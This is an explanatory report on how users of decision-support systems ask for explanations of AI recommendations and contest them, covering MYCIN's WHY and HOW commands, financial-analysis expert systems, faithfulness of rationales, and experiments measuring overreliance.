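# User-initiated explanation and contestation of AI recommendations in decision-support systems

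## What a user can ask about a recommendation

A decision-support system is software that recommends a course of action and leaves the decision to a person. Hospitals use such systems to suggest diagnoses and drugs, lenders use them to rate loan applicants, and judges in some countries consult them before deciding on bail. Many let the user ask where a recommendation comes from, what supports it or what the other options are, and some also accept objections. This report examines what happens when people ask and object, and whether doing so helps them notice that a recommendation is wrong.

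For example, a doctor is treating a 74-year-old woman for a bladder infection, and the hospital's system recommends nitrofurantoin, a common antibiotic. He hesitates because he thinks he remembers that her kidneys are weak. Nitrofurantoin reaches the bladder through the kidneys, so it works poorly in patients with weak kidneys. He can act on this doubt in four ways.

### Source, reason, alternatives, dispute

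The doctor can ask for the source. A helpful answer would include the passage of the prescribing guideline behind the recommendation, in a form he can open and read, and the blood test from which the system took the patient's kidney function. Fok and Weld (2023) give a simple example in *In Search of Verifiability*. If a system says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted text that states this, the user can verify the answer by reading that sentence. The doctor has more to check, because the guideline passage supports only the general rule. He also has to check that the rule fits this patient, since the system may have applied the right threshold for kidney function to a blood test from two years ago.

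A user who asks for the reason behind a recommendation may be asking one of several questions. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020, *Questioning the AI*) treat an explanation as an answer to a question and sort users' questions into nine categories. Four concern the system in general: what data it learned from, what its output means, how well it performs and how it works. The other five concern a particular output: why this result, why not another, what if the input were different, what would have to change to get another result, and how much could change without altering this one. The suitable explanation technique depends on the question. A feature attribution, which scores how much each input pushed the output up or down, answers "why". A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. Liao and colleagues doubt that a list of influential inputs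 alone helps a doctor much, since a doctor may gain little from learning that sneezing and headache contributed to a prediction of flu.

"Why" is ambiguous in another way. The doctor could be asking what led the system to recommend nitrofurantoin or what medical grounds there are for giving it, and answering one question may not answer the other. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar observation by the computer scientist Ed Felten that people may understand how an algorithm works and still want to know how its results fit a legal or moral code.

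The doctor can ask about the alternatives. According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), users may ask "why not" when a prediction surprises them, and perhaps this doctor expected fosfomycin, another antibiotic. A helpful answer would compare the case for and against each drug in this patient. Good reasons for nitrofurantoin alone would not show that it is better than fosfomycin. Fok and Weld illustrate this with a maze that has three exits, where the task is to find the exit with the shortest route. Drawing the route to the recommended exit shows that one can get there, but checking that it is the nearest requires the shortest routes to all three. They offer this as a conjecture about what would help people, but the logic applies to any recommendation of the best option among several.

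Finally, he can dispute the recommendation. A challenge is an objection he puts to the system. Contestation is broader and covers any attempt to have a recommendation or decision changed, including correcting the patient's record or appealing to a senior colleague. An override is his decision to prescribe something else, whether or not he tells the system. How the system should respond to a challenge depends on whether the challenge is sound. If the blood test is out of date, the recommendation should change once he supplies the new one. If he has confused this patient with another, the recommendation should stand, and he should learn why. A system that always gives way, or never does, is therefore of little use to him. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, lists the ability to contest or change AI advice among under-explored research topics.

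### The user and the affected person

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) recommends asking future users of a system what they would ask it, and then why. Their reasons matter because people in different positions ask the same question for different purposes.

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, distinguish six roles around a machine-learning system. Among them are operators, who enter data and read the output, executors, who make the decision, and decision-subjects, who are affected by it. The user, meaning the person who receives a recommendation and decides whether to follow it, is roughly their executor. The affected person is their decision-subject, and often never sees the system. One person can fill all three roles, as when someone plans a drive on a phone. Roles can also be hard to assign. Tomsett and colleagues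 could not quite settle who the executor is in medicine, since the doctor chooses a treatment on the system's advice but the patient ultimately decides whether to have it.

The user mainly wants to know whether the recommendation is right, while the affected person wants to know why the decision went as it did, sometimes from curiosity and sometimes to change it. A rejected loan applicant can use the information that the bank would have lent to her if her debts had been £3,000 lower, but the loan officer learns almost nothing from it about whether refusing her was correct. The interests of the user and the affected person may also conflict, because a lender has reason to worry that applicants who understand the system will game it.

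### Asking takes effort

Some interfaces show an explanation beside every recommendation, while others show one only when the user asks for it. A doctor who has no doubts still sees a permanent explanation, though he may stop reading it after the first week. An on-demand explanation keeps the screen clear, but the doctor must have a doubt before he asks for it. If a recommendation for nitrofurantoin looked fine to him, he would presumably ask nothing, so the errors that look most reasonable are the least likely to prompt a request.

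Even a doubtful user may not ask, because checking whether a recommendation is right takes time and effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh this effort, more or less consciously, when they choose among three strategies: relying on the system, checking its output, or doing the task alone. If checking takes as long as doing the task, people will often skip it. An explanation helps by making the check easier, and higher stakes make the check more worthwhile. If the explanation gives the doctor the date of the blood test and a link to the relevant line of the guideline, checking might take him ten seconds. A link to the whole guideline would save him almost no time.

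Fok and Weld add that verification is a matter of degree, and that sometimes a user can use an explanation to confirm an answer but not to rule it out. If a system's route through a maze crosses a wall, the route is bad, but the maze may still have a way out. Similarly, a poor argument for nitrofurantoin does not show that it is the wrong drug.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A rationale is the set of reasons a system states for its recommendation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish a rationale's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output.

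A rationale can be plausible or faithful without being both. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a language model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy from medical records. Its rationale cites the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin level. The physician finds this sensible and accepts the prediction. The rationale is plausible but unfaithful, because the prediction actually depends on something like the weekday of the appointment. If the model had given the weekday as its reason, the rationale would have been faithful but implausible, and much more useful to the physician, because she would have rejected the prediction.

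She could not have spotted the problem by reading more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone able to judge an explanation's faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and so would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would decide better with the highlights because highlighted punctuation would make them doubt the output, but the highlights would not reflect how the system reached it.

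Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, for example by deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that such tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to judge faithfulness by degree rather than label explanations faithful or unfaithful, because every explanation simplifies the model and will misdescribe it somewhere.

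Agarwal and colleagues hold that explanations in high-stakes fields such as medicine should not sacrifice faithfulness. Fok and Weld think that for a single, isolated decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation lets the user check the answer. A faithful explanation will not expose an error that the system made for a credible reason, and it may lead the user to reject a correct answer that the system reached for a bad reason.

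The disagreement seems to depend on what the user can check. What went on inside the system hardly matters to a doctor who can open the latest blood test. But a physician cannot check a predicted risk of epilepsy on the day, so she has to rely on the account of where the prediction came from. If that account is unfaithful, she has nothing else to go on. Faithfulness also matters to whoever decides whether the hospital should keep using the system.

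### Reliance as a set of rates

Suppose that over some months the doctor receives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The numbers are invented.

| | Doctor follows | Doctor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Recommendation is wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Overreliance is following a wrong recommendation. Vasconcelos and colleagues define its rate as the share of wrong recommendations that the user accepts, which for the doctor is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Underreliance is rejecting a correct recommendation, which the doctor does in 8 out of 80 cases, or 10%. Appropriate reliance is following correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, which the doctor does in 72 + 8 = 80 cases out of 100, or 80%.

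The doctor's 80% score for appropriate reliance makes his judgment look better than it is. A colleague who accepted every recommendation unread would also score 80%, with underreliance of zero and overreliance of 100%. When a system is usually right, accepting everything produces a good score, so the score means little without the overreliance rate. The share of recommendations that the doctor follows, 84%, means even less because it combines good and bad advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) calls this share the agreement percentage and distinguishes it from appropriate reliance.

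The table also doesn't show how the advice changed the doctor's choices. A record of what he would have chosen before seeing each recommendation could show this. Suppose that in the 80 cases where the system was right, he had first chosen the same drug 62 times and a wrong one 18 times. He switched to the right drug in 10 of those 18 cases and kept his wrong choice in 8. In the 20 cases where the system was wrong, he had first chosen the right drug 12 times and switched to the wrong one in 4 of those. In the remaining 8 of the 20, he had already chosen the same wrong drug as the system. The system therefore caused only 4 of his 12 cases of overreliance.

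He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, use two measures that capture this:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the user began wrong and the system was right, the share in which the user switched. Here it is 10/18, or 56%.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the user began right and the system was wrong, the share in which the user held firm. Here it is 8/12, or 67%.

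Raees and Papangelis define overreliance differently, dividing the number of right answers a user abandoned on bad advice by the number of cases where the user and the AI initially disagreed. For the same doctor and the same decisions, this gives 4/30, or 13%, compared with 60% under the earlier definition. Comparing overreliance rates between studies therefore requires checking the denominators first.

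Measures of this second sort require a record of what the user thought before seeing the recommendation. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explicitly assume that people can form their own predictions. Those predictions make it possible to compare the accuracy of the user and system together with the accuracy of each alone. The doctor would have been right 74 times alone, and the system 80 times. Together they are also right 80 times, so he has added nothing to the system's accuracy. In a real clinic, he may see the recommendation before he has formed a view, and then only the simpler rates can be calculated.

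Fok and Weld object to grading reliance by results. A lender might follow a system's recommendation to approve two identical loan applications, then see one borrower repay and the other default. The definitions above would count the lender's reliance as appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second, though nobody could have told the cases apart. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when the user follows a system that can be expected to do better than the user would alone. This objection is strong for loans. It is weaker for the bladder infection, where a blood test available that morning settles whether the drug was suitable, because the rates make most sense when the right answer could be found at the time.

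### Why counting requests is not enough

Counting how often users ask for explanations does not show how well they check recommendations. Suppose the doctor opened the explanation for 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations. He may have opened some without reading them because the next patient was waiting. He may have read others closely and been convinced by a mistaken rationale, in which case asking did harm. For one of the five he never opened, he may have gone straight to the patient's record, seen the date on the blood test and caught the error, but the count would miss that check.

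Raees and Papangelis complain that studies introduce features meant to make users engage but barely measure how users engage with them. A count of explanation requests starts to be informative when studies also report what users did with the wrong recommendations. But people tend to ask when they already have a doubt, so if they reject more errors after opening an explanation, their doubt, rather than the explanation, may be the reason.

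Three questions therefore apply to any such system, from the expert systems of the 1970s to the language models of 2026. How does the system answer the user's request? What does the answer reveal about how the system reached its recommendation? Do people use the answer to catch errors?

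## MYCIN and financial advisers: explanation commands in early expert systems

An expert system is a program that stores the knowledge of specialists, usually as if-then rules, and applies it to a particular case. MYCIN, an expert system developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, identified the bacteria probably causing a patient's infection and recommended antibiotics. It asked the doctor questions about the patient one at a time, and the doctor could type WHY instead of answering.

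According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on MYCIN, Edward Shortliffe added a command called RULE to help with debugging. It displayed the rule the program was working on as LISP code. At weekly meetings, the group noticed that showing the same rule in English would partly explain to a doctor why the program needed an answer. By 1973, RULE printed rules in English. Randall Davis then renamed it WHY, made it repeatable and added a second command, HOW.

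Gorry's 1973 essay, published after he had worked on a kidney-failure program at MIT, pushed the group further. He wanted a program to identify each step and each fact it had used, so that an expert could correct them. The WHY and HOW commands identify the steps and facts. Correcting what the system has stored has a separate history that extends to present-day systems with editable arguments.

### From goals to questions

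MYCIN's rules are short. Under Rule 009, if an organism's Gram stain is negative and its shape is round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. The Gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into two large classes. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which expresses how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

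The program applied these rules backwards, starting from the conclusion it needed and working towards facts it could ask for. To recommend a drug it needed the identity of the organism, so it collected all the rules that draw conclusions about identity and tried them one by one. If a rule had a condition that was still open, settling that condition became a new goal, and MYCIN collected the rules for that goal. For some goals, such as the Gram stain, it had no rules and could only ask the doctor. It recorded these steps in a history tree, which placed each goal below the rule that needed it. The tree also showed which rules succeeded and, for those that failed, which condition was not met.

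### Climbing with WHY, descending with HOW

Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce part of a MYCIN consultation in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection with ORGANISM-1 in hospital, and the doctor responds by typing WHY.

MYCIN first restates the question as it has interpreted it, because a bare "why" could mean several things. It then names the goal one level up the tree, finding the category of the organism, and prints Rule 037, which links the question to that goal. The reply separates the rule's four conditions into those already settled and the one still open. The last column of the table shows what the doctor can find out by following up with HOW.

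| Condition of Rule 037 | Status at question 15 | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Gram stain is negative | Established | The doctor's answer to question 11 |
| Shape is a rod | Established | The doctor does not ask in this example |
| Organism is facultative (grows with or without oxygen) | Established | Rule 027, with 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic |
| Infection began outside hospital | Open | Question 15 itself |

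The reply shows the doctor how his answer will affect the rule's conclusions. If the fourth condition also holds, the rule gives a certainty factor of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence of 0.1 for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

He types WHY again, and MYCIN moves up another level. The category matters because it helps determine the organism's identity through Rule 003. One of the rule's two conditions already holds, since the blood sample came from a sterile site. The other is that the organism shares certain properties with at least one known member of its category. Members that match receive a certainty factor of 0.9. The doctor could keep typing WHY until he reached the top goal of the consultation.

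The HOW command traces MYCIN's reasoning in the opposite direction from WHY, showing how the system established a statement. MYCIN numbers every statement in its replies, so the doctor can type HOW 1.3 to find out where the third condition came from. The reply cites Rule 027 and its two certainty factors. When the doctor types HOW 1.1 to ask about the Gram stain, MYCIN replies, "You said so [question 11]."

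That last reply is probably the most useful of the four for catching an error. If the doctor mistyped the result at question 11, he can see at once that everything since has depended on it, and he can check it against the laboratory report in a few seconds. The reply about Rule 027 revealed that some evidence pointed to an anaerobic organism. A doctor who stopped at WHY would not have learned this, because WHY listed the third condition as established, in the same form as the Gram stain.

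The answers could also show a doctor that his own opinion had contributed to MYCIN's conclusion. In another example, MYCIN reports a certainty of 0.74 that an organism is *E. coli*. When the doctor asks how it reached this conclusion, the reply lists three rules and the running total after each (0.47, 0.55 and 0.74). It also lists his answer to question 9, where he had suggested *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3. If he took the 0.74 as independent support for his suggestion, he would be counting that suggestion twice.

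After the consultation, the doctor could type questions in ordinary English, provided he named the organism or culture by its label. MYCIN matched his words against a dictionary of about 1,400 terms and some 50 question patterns. He could ask about alternatives, such as why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus. MYCIN would reply that only Rule 033 could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and that the rule required a round organism. If he then asked why the organism wasn't round, MYCIN would answer that it was definitely a rod.

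MYCIN also gave sensible answers to questions with a mistaken premise. If a doctor asked why it had not concluded that the organism was *E. coli* when in fact it had, the program explained how it had reached that conclusion. This is the closest the question-answering described by Scott and colleagues comes to handling a challenge. A doctor could find the step he disagreed with and ask where it came from, but he could not debate with the program whether it was right.

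### Why the answers were faithful

MYCIN printed the rules it had run. Scott and colleagues explain that MYCIN's developers built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template. The program translated a rule into English by filling in the blanks in these templates. Nobody had to write a separate explanation for Rule 037, and if someone changed the rule, the explanation changed with it. When a user asks a language model for its reasons, by contrast, the model generates new text, which may not match what produced its answer.

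This guarantee covers the content of the rules better than it covers the way MYCIN used them. To explain why a rule had failed or had never been considered, the explanation program needed information about how the rule interpreter worked. Programmers had written that information by hand into small routines, one for each type of question; the program did not read the interpreter's code. If they had changed the interpreter without updating a routine, the explanation would have been wrong. The history tree limited this risk because it recorded what had happened in the case at hand.

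Replies that were faithful to the program's reasoning could still be hard to use, because each one normally covered a single rule. To follow the whole argument, a doctor had to ask for the rules one by one and put them together.

WHY would have printed a mistaken rule as readily as a sound one. Doctors who knew the medicine might have spotted the mistake, so the display gave them a real check. But those who turned to MYCIN because they did not know the medicine could not judge a rule without the grounds for it, which MYCIN did not have.

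### What nobody had written down

William Clancey built GUIDON, a tutoring program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He expected to rely mainly on MYCIN's existing explanations, but they helped very little. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) blames the assumption that expert knowledge fits into a uniform set of loosely connected if-then rules. The rules contained the experts' conclusions but not the medical reasons for them or the plan the experts were following.

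Clancey's best-known example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight, because the drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN contained the age limit but nothing about bones or teeth. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* applies the rule to a child with an infection that may be fatal and that tetracycline would cure. A doctor who knows the reason for the rule will override it, because saving the child's life matters more than preventing black teeth. Without knowing the reason, a doctor can't tell whether this case is an exception.

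The same gap affected recommendations for drug combinations. For *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in the blood, MYCIN's first choices all combined carbenicillin with a second antibiotic. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, note that the rule does not mention synergy, meaning that the two drugs work better together than separately. Without that explanation, a doctor might reasonably wonder whether one drug would be enough.

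When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed in, they often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were plainly working it out on the spot. He therefore avoids saying that the experts had left out steps they consciously take. He also warns that an explanation may be false and still help people remember a rule. Medical students had long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Research has discredited that explanation, but it is still a handy way to remember the sign.

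A related problem was that doctors could easily misread the certainty factors. Clancey says that in rules about causes, these factors generally combine how probable a diagnosis is with how important it is to consider when choosing treatment. For example, the rule about patients on steroids gives *E. coli* a factor of 0.4 as a cause of bacterial meningitis, and some of that may reflect the danger of leaving *E. coli* untreated. MYCIN did use this number in its reasoning, but it printed the number as the strength of the evidence, and a doctor could not separate the two judgments.

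MYCIN's explanations also lacked strategy, the plan behind the order of the questions. Internally, WHY meant roughly "which rule needs this, and what does that rule conclude?" A doctor could not have used it to learn why MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids. The alcoholism question came first because its rule had the lower number. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numeric order, which was the order in which people had entered them.

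Rule authors often ordered the conditions within a rule deliberately, for example to establish that the patient had meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial. Some conditions served only to prevent silly questions. The alcoholism rule, for instance, required the patient to be over 17 because its authors assumed that younger patients were not alcoholics. On the screen, this age limit looked like a medical criterion, so a doctor with a 16-year-old patient who drank heavily would have had to guess that it was there only to avoid a question.

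### Attempts at repair

One way to supply the missing reasons was to record them while building the system. Swartout did this around 1981 with XPLAIN, which produced a program to advise on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. As Wallis and Shortliffe describe it, a medical expert gave facts and principles to a "writer" program, which used them to construct the advising program and kept a trace of its decisions. When a user later asked about a step, the explanation could draw on the trace and the medical knowledge behind it. XPLAIN also recorded which kinds of user were likely to care about each part of the program.

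If someone had built MYCIN this way, the tetracycline rule would have come from a general principle about avoiding harmful side effects and a stored fact about teeth, and a doctor could have asked for both. The justification stays faithful because the program derives the rule from the medical reason, instead of someone adding the reason later as a comment. But someone has to spell out the principles in enough detail for a program to write another program from them.

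Clancey concentrated on strategy. With Letsinger he reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which stated its diagnostic strategy separately from the medical facts. The program now contained the reasons for the order of its questions. One of its higher-level rules, which came after the rule for common causes, was "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them". When bacterial meningitis was a possible diagnosis, the program looked up which causes of that disease counted as unusual and considered each in turn. Like a physician, it asked whether the patient's defences were weak in general before asking about a low white blood cell count.

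Converting MYCIN's rules for NEOMYCIN took many hours with the people who had written them, who had to help work out what the rules were for. The conversion also made explanation harder in one respect, because a general rule about unusual causes tells a doctor little when translated into English. Hasling and Clancey, who wrote NEOMYCIN's versions of WHY and HOW, had to connect each general step to the particular patient.

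To supply the medical reasons, Clancey tried something more modest. He wrote a program that restated the patient data in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For the rule that links alcoholism to one type of bacterium, it explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs, and that it weakens the patient's defences. This would help a student, but it answers only the second "why" question in the nitrofurantoin example, the one about medical grounds. MYCIN had reached its conclusion without any of these steps. Clancey doubts that MYCIN should have used them, because many can't be observed directly and experts tend to bring in causal arguments afterwards, to check that a diagnosis fits.

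Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that reasoned over a network of medical causes and effects and adjusted its explanations to the user's expertise. Each concept had scores for complexity and importance, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. An explanation included a concept if its complexity fell between the user's expertise and an upper limit, by default two points higher. It also included any concept whose importance was at least two points above the user's expertise, regardless of complexity.

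One example explains how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones. The full chain has eight concepts. A user with expertise 3 learns that the gland raises calcium in the blood and that this causes the stones. If she asks for more detail, the complexity range widens to 3–7, and the reply includes the breakdown of bone and the calcium in her patient's urine. A user with expertise 6 gets those steps plus the activity of the cells that break down bone. High blood calcium, with a complexity of 3, would be too elementary for him, but it stays in because its importance is 8.

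The shorter replies are easier to read but less informative about uncertainty. Some links in the chain have certainty factors of only 0.5 or 0.6, yet the sample replies state each cause without qualification and omit the numbers, which MYCIN's clumsy printouts included. The prototype also let its builders attach ready-made text to a rule where they had not broken the mechanism into smaller steps. Such text stays accurate only if someone updates it when the rule changes. Wallis and Shortliffe's sample dialogues show that the design works as intended, but not whether it helps readers make better decisions.

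### Who asked, and for what

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion as the MYCIN group's reasons for wanting explanations. The 200 physicians the group surveyed rated good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable system. But people may rarely use a feature they want. Wallis and Shortliffe mention that users could add a number to WHY to get a summary of several rules at once, but seldom did because they had to choose the level of detail themselves. Persuasion is also an awkward goal, because a doctor is worse off if the system persuades them to accept a wrong recommendation.

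In *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996) complained that since MYCIN, people had assumed knowledge-based systems must provide explanations but had no theory of why anyone would use the explanations. They proposed studying what makes users ask for them, including users' expertise and whether they agree with the system. Several of the resulting experiments used financial analysis, where professionals and accounting students could work on the same case.

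A typical system was FINALYZER, which assessed a company applying for a loan. Nah and Benbasat (2004) describe its development in *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context*. Six senior analysts with 12 to 23 years of experience thought aloud while working on the case, and the researchers turned their reasoning into analyses and explanations. Users could ask for "reasoning-trace" explanations of why each recommendation mattered, how the system had reached it and how it fitted the overall goal. The system also offered "deep" explanations of financial concepts, which gave a ratio's definition, purpose and relation to other ratios.

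FINALYZER was a simulation. Its reasoning traces looked like MYCIN's, but no rules had run to produce them, so at best they were faithful to the six analysts' reasoning. Simulating the system let the researchers control what everyone saw. Two accounting professors, three doctoral students and two junior analysts tried it out, and none of them noticed that it was a simulation, which illustrates Jacovi and Goldberg's point that people can't judge faithfulness by eye.

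Mao's 1995 dissertation, *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations*, contains the most detailed record of requests. He gave each of 26 experienced professionals and 29 accounting students one of two financial-analysis systems, and the computer logged every request. The systems contained the same information, but one presented the explanations as conventional text and the other connected them with links. *Use of hypertext to provide explanations in knowledge-based systems*, by Mao and Dhaliwal, describes Hyper-FINALYZER, a simulated system that linked explanations in the same way.

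Links led both groups to open more deep explanations. With links, about 37% of these requests came while people were making a judgment rather than studying concepts in the abstract. "How" questions made up 42% of deep requests with links and 28% without. Because the two systems held the same information, the difference must come from how easy it was to reach, which fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument that people weigh the effort of checking. The percentages describe the mix of requests, though, and don't measure how often people asked.

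"How" questions made up a much larger share of professionals' requests than of students', while students asked relatively more "why" and "strategic" questions. Think-aloud recordings suggest that the two groups also used explanations for different purposes. Perhaps an analyst who has assessed hundreds of companies knows why liquidity matters and wants to see how the system got its result, while a student still needs to learn why it matters.

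A further analysis of people thinking aloud over a financial case found that they asked for explanations when something in the output seemed anomalous and they had trouble making sense of it. *Explanations from intelligent systems*, a review of the field by Gregor and Benbasat, adds that people also ask when they want to learn or when they need a particular piece of knowledge to continue the task. They won't ask if it takes too much effort, so the review recommends showing explanations automatically where that is unobtrusive, or putting them behind a link.

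These findings support the concern that users rarely request explanations when an error looks reasonable. A financial analyst who expects a low liquidity rating and gets one has little reason to open the explanation, even if the system mistakenly used last year's accounts.

### Agreement and accuracy

Mao found that people decided more accurately with links, but whether this shows that explanations help depends largely on what "accurate" means. In later work with the same kind of system, Mao and Benbasat reported that novices asked for more deep explanations than experts did and moved closer to the judgments of the analysts behind the system. Nah and Benbasat call this closeness "congruence". If Mao scored accuracy in the same way, which seems likely, participants could become more accurate simply by agreeing with the system. That may be a real improvement if the system is well made, but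 it is not evidence that explanations help people notice when the system is wrong.

An experiment with 146 insolvency professionals (64 partners or managers and 82 more junior staff) had the advantage of a fully working system, which offered explanations at two points. While entering data, users could read how the pieces of information relate to one another. After the recommendation appeared, they could ask about the result. The junior staff made more use of the early explanations and of definitions. The senior professionals made more use of the later explanations and of explanations of procedure, which agrees with Mao's finding that experts want to know how.

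People were more likely to follow the recommendation when explanations were available. Among the senior professionals, those who used the later explanations more also followed the advice more. They may have examined the reasoning and found it sound, but people chose how many explanations to open, and those who already took the system seriously may have opened more. Some of the greater agreement may also be overreliance. To tell whether the insolvency professionals benefited, one would need to see how they responded to recommendations known to be wrong.

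Nah and Benbasat's experiment shows the problem most clearly. They put 18 professional analysts and 27 students in groups of three. Each participant first rated a fictitious company, Canacom, from 1 to 10 on six scales, including liquidity and management quality. The groups then discussed the case while viewing FINALYZER on a large screen. An assistant opened explanations at the group's request, so that no member could take over the mouse. Finally, each group agreed on six ratings.

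The researchers compared these ratings with the consensus of the six analysts whose reasoning had gone into FINALYZER. They added up the distances from this benchmark on the six scales, so a lower total means closer agreement. The students' groups finished with an average total of 4.9, having moved 4.3 points closer to the benchmark, while the professionals' groups finished at 6.8, having moved 1.7 points closer. The students also found the system more useful than the professionals did. In an earlier study, Nah and Benbasat had found that the explanations shifted a group's ratings more than the analyses did.

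If the benchmark is right, the students made better decisions than professionals with an average of 13 years' experience. Nah and Benbasat lean towards a psychological explanation of the professionals' behaviour, in which experts have a personal stake in their judgments and so read critically but also defensively, looking for reasons to keep their initial opinion.

Closeness to the six analysts' ratings may not measure skill at judging companies, however. If it did, one would expect the professionals to start closer than the students, but before anyone had seen FINALYZER, the two groups were about equally close. The samples are small and could easily miss a modest difference. The company was also fictional, so no later default or repayment could show whose ratings were right.

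The paper also quotes one of the professionals at work, responding to FINALYZER's conclusion that Canacom was accepting lower asset turnover (fewer sales for each pound of assets) in exchange for a higher profit margin. He called the conclusion dangerous. Both figures were correct, he said, but nothing showed that one had led to the other. The margin might have come from a better computer, and the low turnover might just have been bad management.

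He seems to have used the explanation as intended, rather than reacted out of wounded pride. He read the reasoning, found the step that inferred a cause from two facts, and explained what was wrong with it. But FINALYZER's screens only displayed concepts, data and recommendations, and gave users no way to enter an objection. Any effect of his argument on his group's ratings could appear in the results only as distance from the benchmark.

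## Meal planning and face matching: AI advice shown only on request

The studies of financial analysis scored decisions by how well they agreed with the experts behind the system, so they could not show whether people catch the system's errors. Later experiments have used tasks with known answers and systems that are sometimes wrong, and some have shown the AI's advice or its explanation only when the user presses a button.

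### A button, a first guess and a 30-second wait

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked people to make meals healthier. Participants saw a photograph of a meal, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten ingredients.

The researchers set a simulated AI to give correct advice 75% of the time. Its errors all occurred because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing an ingredient that was already low in them. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, then gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of four replacements. The AI ranked replacements by these two figures, so the explanation faithfully described that step. The list of ingredients was more useful for catching errors,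 because if the photograph showed a heap of rice and the list did not include rice, the participant could see what the AI had missed.

The experiment compared six conditions:

- No AI: participants saw only the photograph.
- Explanation: the advice and explanation appeared at once.
- Uncertainty: the same, with a confidence percentage whenever the AI was unsure.
- On demand: the advice and explanation appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
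- Update: participants answered alone, then saw the advice and explanation and could change their answer.
- Wait: the advice and explanation appeared after 30 seconds.

The last three are "cognitive forcing functions", a term from medicine for tools, such as checklists, that interrupt quick judgements. Buçinca and colleagues analysed data from 199 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant answered two blocks of 12 scored questions. Each block used a different design and included three wrong recommendations. The table shows which ingredient people chose to replace when the AI was wrong.

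| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI (overreliance) | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |

The forcing designs reduced the damage from bad advice, but people with no AI still did much better on these questions. The drop in overreliance holds only for finding the ingredient. For the complete decision, which included choosing the replacement, overreliance was 30% with immediate advice and 26% with the forcing designs, a difference that was not significant.

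Across all questions, whether the AI was right or wrong, people found the ingredient 56% of the time with immediate advice and 57% with the forcing designs. These averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy was about 72% with immediate advice and 67% with the forcing designs. The forcing designs helped people resist bad advice but also led them to miss good advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

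The experiment does not isolate the effect of requesting an explanation. The button hid the advice as well as the explanation, so a participant who didn't click had no wrong advice to follow. Overreliance could have fallen even if nobody had read an explanation. The three forcing designs also did not differ significantly from one another, and Buçinca and colleagues report their results together. They do not report how often people clicked, so it is unclear whether the on-demand group mostly ignored the AI or opened its advice every time.

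Participants found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do worst with the systems they liked and trusted most. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch when they had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before judging its draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, but participants thought "what if" questions about changing a step were more helpful. Users' opinions about which design helps them therefore seem a poor basis for choosing one.

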